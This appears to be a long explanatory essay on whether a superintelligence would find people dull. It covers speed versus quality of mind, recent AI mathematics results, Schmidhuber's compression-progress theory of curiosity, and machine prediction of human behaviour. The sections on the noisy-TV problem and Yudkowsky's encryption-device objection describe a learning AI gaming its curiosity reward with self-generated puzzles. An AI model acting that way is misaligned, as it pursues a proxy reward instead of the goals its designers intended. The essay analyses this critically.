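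Enhancement might still let people keep up with AI. Small shifts in an average have large effects at the extremes. If every child gained seven IQ points, the share above 145 would rise about fourfold, and those are the people most likely to do unusual scientific work. Iterated selection could fit many generations into a few years, and emulation would not require waiting for anyone to grow up. AI progress might also slow because of technical obstacles or because governments agree to restrain it. Even if enhanced people could not outthink machines, they might design safer ones. *New Paper*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, suggests that iterated selection and emulation may be the only enhancement technologies powerful enough to greatly improve the odds of safer machines.

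The same institute points out that a larger supply of clever researchers could have the opposite effect. It might speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety, because capabilities work is easier to divide among many people. Selection would also reach few children for a long time, since according to Exame only 2.8 per cent of American babies are born through IVF. The gains would spread slowly too, because each enhanced child has to grow up and be educated, whereas a company that improves an AI system can copy the improvement to every machine it runs.

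The second case is stronger for every method that leaves people with biological brains. A person who gained seven points, or even thirty, would still have nerves as slow as ours and would not read much faster. Such people could keep up with AI only if it barely improved for a generation. Emulated minds could in principle keep pace because they would run on the same hardware as AI, but emulation has made the least progress of any method so far, and anyone who was emulated would be on the way to becoming a post-human mind.

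## Would a superintelligence differ from people in kind or only in speed?

Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. It does best on work that its members can split up. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, adds that its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer, roughly as people are cleverer than chimpanzees, and can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice.

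A superintelligence that was only fast, or only numerous, would have the same sort of thoughts as people, so with enough patience it could explain any of them to us. But a quality superintelligence might have thoughts it could not explain to any human.

### A million times faster

Suppose a mind works exactly as ours does but a million times faster. One second of human speech would then last, for that mind, a million seconds:

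1,000,000 s ÷ 86,400 s/day ≈ 11.6 days

At an ordinary speaking rate of 160 words a minute, a single word would take more than four days to arrive, and a twelve-word sentence would take more than seven weeks. An hour's conversation would last 114 years.

Musk had this sort of delay in mind when he made his remark about the tree in August 2019, while debating Alibaba founder Jack Ma at an AI conference in Shanghai. In the transcript that Boreham and Ding published with *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*, Musk says that a millisecond is an eternity to a very powerful computer, and that human speech would sound to it like slow wheezing or whale song. He puts our output at a few hundred bits a second and a computer's at a terabit, or a trillion bits. He concludes that the computer would "just get impatient, if nothing else", and that dealing with people "would be like talking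 to a tree".

This argument is about how fast people talk, not what they say. Albert Einstein dictating the theory of relativity would have sounded just as slow. News reports mixed slowness with stupidity, as when NDTV described machines that would tire of "dumb, slow humans". Musk also claimed that AI would be vastly cleverer than people, and asked whether a chimpanzee can really understand a human, but that is a separate argument, which the remark about the tree doesn't support.

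Delay makes a conversation dull only for a listener who has to sit and wait. People who play chess by post may wait a week for a move, but they spend the week on other things. A fast mind could likewise do other things while a simple program collected our words, then read each sentence once it was complete. People can also stay interested in something very slow. In 1927 a physicist at the University of Queensland set up a funnel of pitch, a tar that shatters under a hammer, to show that it flows. Only nine drops had fallen by 2014, yet people watched a live video of the funnel in the hope of seeing the next one.

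A mind a million times faster than ours could also listen to more people. In the time one person takes to say a word, it could hear a word from each of a million people and give every word as much attention as we do. There are more than eight billion people, so if everyone talked at once, it would hear the equivalent of 8,000 voices at normal speed. It would find nearly everything else slow too. A human cell in a laboratory dish divides about once a day, which would feel like once in 2,700 years. If slowness alone made things dull, the mind would find biology, weather and most of chemistry as dull as people.

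### Are some problems closed to human minds?

The American astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson often argues for a difference in kind by comparing us with chimpanzees, whose DNA differs from ours by one to a few per cent, depending on how one counts. The cleverest chimpanzees can stack boxes to reach a banana and learn some signs, as a human toddler can, while people build space telescopes. Tyson imagines a species as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees. Its toddlers might do Stephen Hawking's physics in their heads, and its scientists might regard Hawking as a bright animal.

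The thought experiment shows that a small physical change can make a huge mental difference, but not that another such step is available. Most differences between the two genomes probably have no effect on the mind, and there is no reason to expect another one per cent of difference to bring an equal gain. Perhaps our ancestors crossed a threshold that can only be crossed once, such as gaining the ability to use language.

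The linguist Noam Chomsky argues more directly that because people are animals, we should expect our minds to have limits, as other animals' minds do. A rat can learn to run a complicated maze, but not one in which it has to turn at every prime-numbered fork (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). It has no concept of a prime number, so extra practice doesn't help. He also argues that the inborn structure that lets children learn a language so easily must make other things hard or impossible. He calls questions within our reach "problems" and those beyond it "mysteries".

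In his 1989 paper "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?", the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. His example is the connection between the brain and experience. We find experiences by looking inward and cells by examining a brain, but neither method reveals what connects them. McGinn concluded that we will probably never understand the connection, though a differently built mind might.

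It is hard to tell a question people can't answer from one they haven't answered yet. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte said nobody would ever know the chemical composition of the stars, and within about thirty years astronomers were working it out from starlight. The parallel isn't exact, because Comte was wrong about what evidence people could get, while McGinn's claim is about concepts. But people may have failed to explain consciousness only because they haven't worked on it for long enough.

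### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch describes people as "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He takes the idea partly from computing. In 1936 Turing showed that a single machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, given the right program and enough time and memory. A pocket calculator falls short of this standard, but all machines that meet it can perform the same computations. Deutsch thinks explanation has a similar threshold, which people have crossed and chimpanzees have not. If he is right, a superintelligence could differ from us only in speed and memory, and we can add to both. Deutsch likens the claim that the world contains things no human could ever understand to belief in the supernatural.

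The part about computing is sound, but it only shows what is possible in principle. If a superintelligence runs on a computer, a person with a pencil and enough paper could eventually carry out every step of its thinking. Musk's example was a one-exaflop machine, which performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. At one operation a second, the person would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, to work through one second of the machine's thought.

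She also might not understand any of it. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with his story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing a word of the language. Deutsch accepts that following rules isn't understanding, so he must also claim that people can build up any explanation from steps they can grasp. Nobody has proved this the way Turing proved his result about computation. If understanding some idea required holding twenty unfamiliar things in mind at once, and nobody could break it into smaller parts, then more paper and time wouldn't help someone who can hold about four.

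Even if Deutsch is right in principle, people have limited time. A proof that would take a clever reader 500 years is within human understanding in his sense, but no one lives long enough to finish it. Better exposition can shorten the work, and longer lives or improved memory can also help, but these may not be enough.

### More than one scale

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, rejects an assumption both sides share, that minds can be ranked from lower to higher. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) asks the reader to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, and says that no scientific measure can do it. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could, but is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning and that AI will produce many strange kinds of mind rather than a single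 one superior to ours. He is not persuaded by Turing's result either, because it ignores the limits on time and memory that real thinkers face.

Kelly is right that intelligence has no single scale, but one mind can still be better than another on every scale. An adult is better than a two-year-old at arithmetic, planning, conversation and finding her way home, so we can call the adult more capable without combining these into one number. Bostrom's definition requires only that sort of lead, in virtually every domain that matters. Kelly objects that engineers always face trade-offs and can't make one machine best at everything, but this is true only for a fixed budget. A van can't be both roomier and faster than every car of the same price, but a rich enough buyer can have both a roomy van and a racing car. Similarly, a data centre can run many kinds of program.

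His objection does fit today's AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Can mathematicians follow the machines?

Mathematics offers the best available test, because AI systems now produce results that no person had found, and experts can try to understand them. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, is less useful. The best system scored about 5 per cent in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). But the people who set the problems already knew the answers, so a high score can't show that a machine has produced mathematics that people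 are unable to understand.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. About 42 per cent of the results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

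OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and corrected fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) ran all the Lean proofs through a checker and found them consistent, but admitted that he understood none of them. Soon after the release, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

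A Lean proof also has to match the statement that people care about. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper.

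Experts could not follow some of the manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim, whose own work the result has simplified, isn't sure that anybody understands the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report.

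Experts understand another result from the release much better. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a formula whose zeros (the inputs that make it equal zero) determine how the prime numbers thin out. It says that all the zeros that matter have a real part, one of their two coordinates, of 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of a weaker "quasi-Riemann" result, that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported less than two weeks later that number theorists had worked through the proof and found no new concepts in it. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

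Scientific American reached a similar verdict on an AI result about infinite groups. The key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and the magazine credits the model with superhuman patience in combining known ideas but sees no profound leap. We would expect such a result from a mind that differs from ours mainly in speed.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines long and written in Lean, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent programs had checked the proof and two had confirmed that it proves the right statement. Hardly anyone now doubts that the hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet explain why it is. Hindustan Times'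 *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that Alpöge chose the approach, but admits that Claude outpaced him and that his summary of its part "might make zero sense". Terence Tao, one of the most eminent living mathematicians, says in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the proof.

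Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. At an hour a page, which is quick for difficult mathematics, and 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need 125 years to read it. So people could follow the proof in principle, but no one person could read all of it in its present form. A computer can check each step, and a person could follow any step she picked, but that doesn't give her an explanation of the whole.

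Human mathematicians had already produced something similar in the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry. It took about a hundred authors and more than 10,000 pages, and few people, if any, have mastered all of it. Alpöge expects most of his own argument to become unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler one. The number theorist Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026) in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, says "Now the work on RH can begin" and compares Alpöge to someone who has taken a book off a library shelf for everyone to try to read.

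Deutsch's view will look stronger if mathematicians extract a short, clear proof over the next few years, and Chomsky's would if they studied a careful exposition for decades and still couldn't see why the theorem holds. The evidence so far favours a difference in speed, because the obstacles are length and bad writing, and the results that experts have worked through turned out to use familiar ideas. But this is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because today's models learned their mathematics from human books and papers, so we would expect them to think in human concepts. A mind that had gone on developing for centuries by its own methods might not.

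### Slow correspondents or ants

If a superintelligence differed from people only in speed, it would wait a long time for their replies, but the replies could contain ideas it hadn't yet had, and it could explain its plans to people. It wouldn't have to spend 114 years of its own time on every hour-long lesson, because it could write the lesson in an instant and leave a slower program to teach it. People could then question the plans, object to them and bargain.

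If the difference is one of kind, our position would be closer to that of ants. An engineer building a road across an anthill can't explain the road to the ants, however slowly she speaks, and they can't propose another route. She might still find ants fascinating, because a creature can interest her without understanding her. But she could learn from them only by studying them, since they couldn't deliberately tell her anything.

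Even if Deutsch is right, a person with an ordinary lifespan could end up close to the ants' position. She would not have time to read the machine's full plan and would have to accept its summary, although she could still ask for the reasons behind any one step.

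## What makes something dull to a mind that learns?

A creature need not be clever to hold an observer's attention. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has developed the most complete theory of what makes things interesting. Since the early 1990s he has argued that a thing interests a learner only while the learner is still discovering patterns in it.

### Counting the bits saved

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes a learner that works in four steps:

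1. It stores everything it observes. Schmidhuber calculates that half the connections in a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at 100,000 bits a second, about the rate of a film with reasonable resolution.
2. It looks for regularities that let it describe the store in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity, for example, takes only a few symbols to write down, and it shortens a great many separate records of falling apples.
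3. When it finds a shorter description, it gives itself a reward in proportion to the number of bits saved.
4. It chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward of this kind in future.

The number of bits saved in the third step is the learner's compression progress. Let L(D, t) be the number of bits that the learner needs at time t to describe some data D. Then:

interest in D at time t = L(D, t − 1) − L(D, t)

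Schmidhuber words this differently. He calls data "beautiful" to an observer who can describe it briefly, and defines interestingness as the rate at which beauty changes. But he also makes beauty proportional to the number of bits needed to describe the data, which would make the messiest data the most beautiful and give interesting data a negative score. Measuring beauty by the number of bits saved avoids this problem.

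Both lengths in the formula must refer to the same data. Otherwise a learner would seem to have become worse at compression just because it had added a page to its store. The lengths must also include the learner's own rules, or it could copy the whole record into those rules and appear to have compressed it to nothing.

Suppose a learner watches a house across the street and notes every hour whether the kitchen light is on. After a thousand hours, or about six weeks, it has a record of 1,000 bits. It notices that the household keeps regular hours, which cuts the description to 400 bits. Next it notices that breakfast is later on Sundays, which cuts it to 390. The rest depends on things the learner can't see through the window, so it can't shorten the description any further.

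| What the learner observes | Bits at first | After one step | After two | After three | Interest at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen light | 1,000 | 400 | 390 | 390 | 600, 10, 0 |
| Kitchen light, more capable learner | 1,000 | 390 | 390 | 390 | 610, 0, 0 |
| White noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Dark room | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

White noise and a dark room are opposites by most measures, because the noise is completely unpredictable and the darkness completely predictable. Neither has a description that the learner can shorten, so both are dull. (The figures for the dark room assume a learner that already expects the dark to stay dark.)

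The more capable learner gets the same 610 bits from the kitchen light but finishes sooner. But ability can also make things more interesting. The digits of π look random to a learner that only counts how often each digit occurs, so it would find them as dull as static. A learner that could search through computer programs might find a short one that prints them all, and save nearly all the bits it would otherwise need to store them. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) gives the example of Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music, which listeners tend to enjoy more once they have studied its rules.

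This is at best an incomplete theory of human taste. Schmidhuber claims that it covers art, music and jokes, and he presented it in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting live from the talk, objected that most creativity does the opposite of stripping things down, citing a Jackson Pollock painting. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) adds that people like rewards arranged so that they aren't satisfied too soon.

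Experiments partly support the theory. In 2012 Celeste Kidd and colleagues found that seven- and eight-month-old babies soon looked away from sequences that were very predictable or very surprising. In 2021 Alexandr Ten and colleagues let adults choose freely among guessing games, one of which had no pattern to learn. The players' choices depended partly on how fast they were improving, as Schmidhuber would expect, and partly on how well they were already doing, which his theory leaves out. But an engineer could build this drive into a machine whether or not it explains human taste.

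### Surprise and the noisy TV

Schmidhuber's first design, in 1990, rewarded a learner for its prediction errors. One can measure such an error in bits as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the learner gave to what happened. The design was based on the assumption that a learner would improve wherever its predictions were bad.

Information gain measures instead how far an observation changes the learner's beliefs. For each hypothesis, multiply its probability after the observation by the logarithm of how much that probability has grown, then add up the results:

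information gain = Σ after × log₂(after ÷ before)

A coin toss shows the difference between surprise and information gain. Suppose a learner thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. It gives tails a probability of one in four, so if the coin lands tails, the surprise is two bits. The learner now knows the coin is fair, so its confidence in that hypothesis has doubled from a half to one, which is an information gain of one bit. Each later toss will still surprise the learner by one bit, but it will learn nothing more about the coin.

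A learner that sought surprise would therefore keep tossing the coin forever. Television static is like thousands of coins tossed at once, and researchers call this failure the "noisy TV" problem. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues demonstrated it with a program that explored a simulated maze and was rewarded for its prediction errors. They added a television to the maze and let the program switch it to a random channel. Because every switch produced a picture the program had failed to predict, it took far longer to learn its way to the goal, though some runs eventually got there.

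Researchers have found several ways round the problem. In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed a second network that learned to predict how much the first would improve. Static kept producing large errors but hardly changed the first network in the long run, so the second learned to predict no improvement from it. In another 2018 paper, Burda and others rewarded a program for errors in predicting what a fixed, randomly chosen network would output for each picture it saw. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same picture, so the reward fades as pictures become familiar. The program scored above the human average at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which some earlier programs had scored nothing, but static that never repeats could in principle still distract it. A third method trains several models and rewards the program where their predictions differ. The models should all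 come to predict the same average for static, so the reward disappears.

Information gain avoids the trap if the learner cares only about general hypotheses, such as whether a coin is fair. But it still differs from compression progress. Someone who memorizes a telephone directory gains information with every entry because her beliefs change, but she finds hardly any rules that would let her compress it. A mind that sought such information might keep collecting facts about individual people long after a mind that sought compression had stopped.

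### Knowing when to give up

The formula measures only the progress a learner has already made, but a learner needs a forecast to choose what to study next. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) therefore redefine interest as the progress a learner can expect from more effort. They ask whether past progress predicts future progress.

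Imagine that the learner tries longer and longer rules on a fixed record. It has now tried every rule of up to t bits, and the last one that helped was m bits long. Under two standard assumptions about which records are likely to occur, the chance that a longer rule will help is roughly:

2^−(t − m)

The chance halves with each extra bit tried without success, so after ten bits it is about one in a thousand. This estimate leaves out a factor that depends on the length of the record. The size of the earlier savings hardly matters compared with how recently the learner made progress.

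The proof allows computing times that no real machine could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple computing systems, about 2.5 billion programs in all. They stopped any program that ran for more than 100,000 steps. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last saving, the less saving was still to come, on average.

A learner that follows this rule will sometimes give up too early, because some records contain a pattern that can be found only after a long stretch without progress. Such records are rare under the assumptions used, but may be more common in the real world. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that living things and the weather have an almost endless supply of regularities, with each discovery leading to new puzzles. For such things, they expect a long history of progress to be a better guide than the most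 recent gap in that progress.

### Would people run out of patterns?

On this theory, people would interest a learner only while it was still finding regularities in them. It would find many in the first person it studied, including sleep, hunger, grammar and embarrassment. The second person would share most of them. Schmidhuber gives the example of faces. Once an observer has stored a typical face, it needs to record only how each new one differs. By the same reasoning, the learner would come to be interested only in what was unusual about each new person.

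If a learner had found every pattern in someone's behaviour and the rest looked random, that person would be as dull to it as someone whose every move it could predict. To stay interesting, people would have to keep producing patterns that the learner could find but had not yet found. People invent new sports, slang and mathematics, and if they are like other living things, the supply of new patterns might last a long time, though a more capable learner would use it up faster.

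People could also become dull long before there was nothing left to learn about them. Schmidhuber's learner loses interest in anything whose regularities take more effort to find than those available elsewhere. It might switch to an easier subject even if it knew it had plenty left to learn about people.

The theory covers only curiosity, and Schmidhuber allows his learner to have other goals. A learner that needed people for some other purpose would have reason to keep watching them however familiar they became. Whether a superintelligence would have such a drive is a separate question.

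Schmidhuber himself expects AIs' interest in humans to fade. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he predicts that AIs will be "super interested in us and their origins" as long as they do not understand life and civilisation. In the long run, he expects them to be much more interested in one another and to move into space, where there is more sunlight. He makes the same prediction in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, where he compares the AIs to anyone who loses interest in something once they understand it.

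In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that frogs are mostly interested in other frogs and politicians in other politicians, so superintelligent AIs will be mostly interested in other superintelligent AIs. But a frog attends to other frogs because it needs a mate, which has nothing to do with compression. A better reason, based on his own theory, is that another superintelligence would keep producing new patterns to find as it made discoveries and changed its behaviour. He also thinks that AIs that had lost interest in people would leave them alone, but this doesn't follow from a theory about what holds an AI's attention.

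### A machine that beats people at being interesting

Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as a goal for advanced AI, arguing that it would lead the AI to value science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, recalls in MIRI's *AI Alignment* that he objected during the questions after Schmidhuber's 2009 talk. He said that a device that encrypts a stream of ones and zeros and then reveals the key would satisfy the goal far better than science or art.

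Suppose the device takes a million ones and encrypts them with a 256-bit key. The result looks like noise, so the learner has to store a million bits. The device then reveals the key. The learner can now store the whole record as "a million ones, encrypted with this key", plus a few thousand bits to describe the encryption method. This saves well over 900,000 bits, more than a thousand times what the learner saved from six weeks of the kitchen light, and the device can immediately start again with a new key.

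An ideal compressor with unlimited time would gain nothing from this, because it would have found the key by trying all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. But any real superintelligence would have limits, and it could not try that many keys (about 10⁷⁷). Burda's program found a crude version of the same trick when it kept changing the channel on its television.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares develop the point in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that such an AI would get more of what it wants from people who produce science and art than from static, but they argue that the devices could provide it thousands or millions of times more often per second than conversations with people could. They suspect that Schmidhuber missed this because he considered only options that a person who loved simple explanations would enjoy.

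The objection relies on Schmidhuber's account of dullness. People would be dull to this AI because it had an easier source of compression progress. But the objection defeats the hope that the drive alone would make an AI value people.

One could reply that the second device teaches the learner nothing new. If the learner were rewarded only for improving its compression method, and it already tried every key it came across, it would decode the second record without improving its method and so earn nothing. Schmidhuber's 2008 formula doesn't clearly work this way, because it measures the length of a program that reproduces the learner's whole history, and that program can become shorter each time a key appears. Even if only better methods were rewarded, the learner could build a different kind of puzzle each time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber name the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape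 generated by a one-line formula, as an artificial object with many layers of regularity.

Their newer definition is no safer. They judge each object together with everything the learner already knows, and count it as most interesting if it allows a shorter description of old material, as a revealed decryption key does. Penalising the learner for computing time would not help, since decryption takes only a moment once it has the key. Rewarding information gain also fails, because a machine could print random telephone directories for the learner to memorise.

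The designers could refuse to count anything the learner had set up for itself. That rule would be hard to define, because a learner sets up every experiment it runs. People would also still be competing with beetles, glaciers and distant galaxies for the learner's interest.

One system, OMNI, does seem to avoid this problem. It uses a language model to pick which tasks are worth learning next, on the assumption that the model has learned from human writing what people find interesting. The model would probably rate the encryption device as pointless, as most people do. But that rating would come from human taste and have little to do with compression. Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that human taste would be a good guide for a very different mind, because such a mind may not be able to learn from the same things a person can.

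## How well can machines already predict people?

Machines now predict a group's average choice fairly well, an individual's next choice less well, and the course of that person's life badly. So if people become dull to a learner once it has no patterns left to find in them, no existing machine has reached that point.

### The average choice

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes an AI model that predicts how groups of Europeans will answer opinion surveys. The model predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for a statistical model based on demographics and about half for guessing. On questions the AI model was not trained on, about 4.5 per cent of the predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real ones. Using the national figures for every group would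 do almost as well, at 5.6 per cent, so most of the accuracy comes from knowing the country's average.

Language models can also predict the results of experiments, though they tend to exaggerate the effects. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran five published experiments on 1,052 American adults and then on simulations of them. The simulations given the most information about each person predicted the relative sizes of the five effects well (a correlation of 0.92), but typically made them about five times too large.

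Averages are easier to predict than individuals because people's quirks cancel out. If 600 people out of 1,000 will choose the left-hand door, a predictor can get the total right without knowing which 600. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that in two sets of tests, simulated people reproduced average effects but gave little information about who would differ from the average.

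### One person's next choice

Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of task. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) trained a single language model, Centaur, on 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices. In many of these tasks, a participant repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Centaur takes the instructions and everything the participant has done so far, then assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

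The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person made, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, and the older, specialised psychological models scored 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave a probability of 64 per cent (e^−0.44) to the choice the person made, and the older models gave 57 per cent (e^−0.56).

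Centaur also handled some changes to the tasks. When a new task added a third slot machine to the usual two, Centaur scored 0.42, while the specialised model did much worse, at 0.98. Its result for logical reasoning, which its training didn't cover, is less impressive. Centaur beat the language model it was built from, but its score of 1.65 means it typically gave the person's answer a probability of only 19 per cent. The questions came from an American law-school admission test whose items normally have five options, so if the study kept that format, giving each option an equal probability would have scored about as well.

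Most critics of Centaur accept that it predicts well but deny that it explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also objects to inferring human-like thought from human-like answers. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could repeat a list of 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven.

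These objections matter less here than in psychology, because a machine could run out of new patterns to find in people without thinking like them. But a mind that had only learned to imitate people might still have the reasons for their behaviour left to discover. Another system, GeCCo, looks for those reasons by writing short, readable programs that describe how people choose. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), its programs matched or beat Centaur. That suggests people follow fairly simple rules in such experiments, perhaps because a choice between two slot machines leaves little room for complex ones.

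Park and colleagues tried to model more of the whole person. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The researchers then gave the transcript to a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the study) and asked it to answer as the participant would on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

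| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| Her interview | 69.4% |
| Her interview and her answers to other surveys | 72.8% |
| The same, using a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| Her own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The first version of the study reported an accuracy of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers after two weeks, which is different from getting 85 per cent of the answers right. With the current figures, always guessing the most common answer would score 75 per cent on that scale (59.3 ÷ 79.5), and the simulation that used interviews and surveys would score 92. A more informative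 comparison is that this simulation closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the participants' own consistency.

A machine could predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them, so 79.5 per cent is not an upper limit. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten, and the exceptions are random. Two of her answers will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a predictor that always gave her usual answer would be right 90 per cent of the time.

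Much of the information in the interviews was redundant for this purpose. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. But even the full interviews didn't help predict choices in games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. No simulation that relied only on the information it was given about a person predicted that person's choices better than the group average did, partly because the simulated players chose the highest-earning option too often.

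Results from other studies are weaker. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict people's personalities from their writing. Many of the predictions had a low average error only because they stayed near the scores that most people get, which made them least useful for unusual people. Park and colleagues found the same fault in simulations that were given only a person's demographic details. These agreed with a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with the real person only 61 per cent of the time. When interviews and surveys were added, agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64 per cent and agreement with the real person rose to 73 per cent. The amount of information about each person may therefore explain some of the disagreement between studies.

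### The course of a life

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 research teams tried to predict how children and their families would be doing when the children were 15. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 American families, nearly all collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. The teams could see the age-15 outcomes for half the families and had to predict them for the rest. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant doing no better than predicting the average for every family.

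*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the best scores as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether the child's main carer had lost a job. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did nearly as well. Salganik and colleagues also found that the teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, so no single team's poor choice of method can explain the failure.

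Predictions have stayed poor even with more computing. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used data on the same families and trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes. The median score was 0.03. Height was one of the most predictable outcomes, at 0.62, but a child's sex and height for her age at nine predicted it almost as well on their own. The researchers used standard methods and left newer ones, including those built on language models, for later work.

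*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a fair test of newer methods on a different outcome. In a contest, 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government records covering nearly six million people, and others used a survey in which the outcome was known for only 1,382 people. The contest scored models by F1, which combines the share of new parents a model finds with the share of its predicted parents who have a child. A perfect score is 1.

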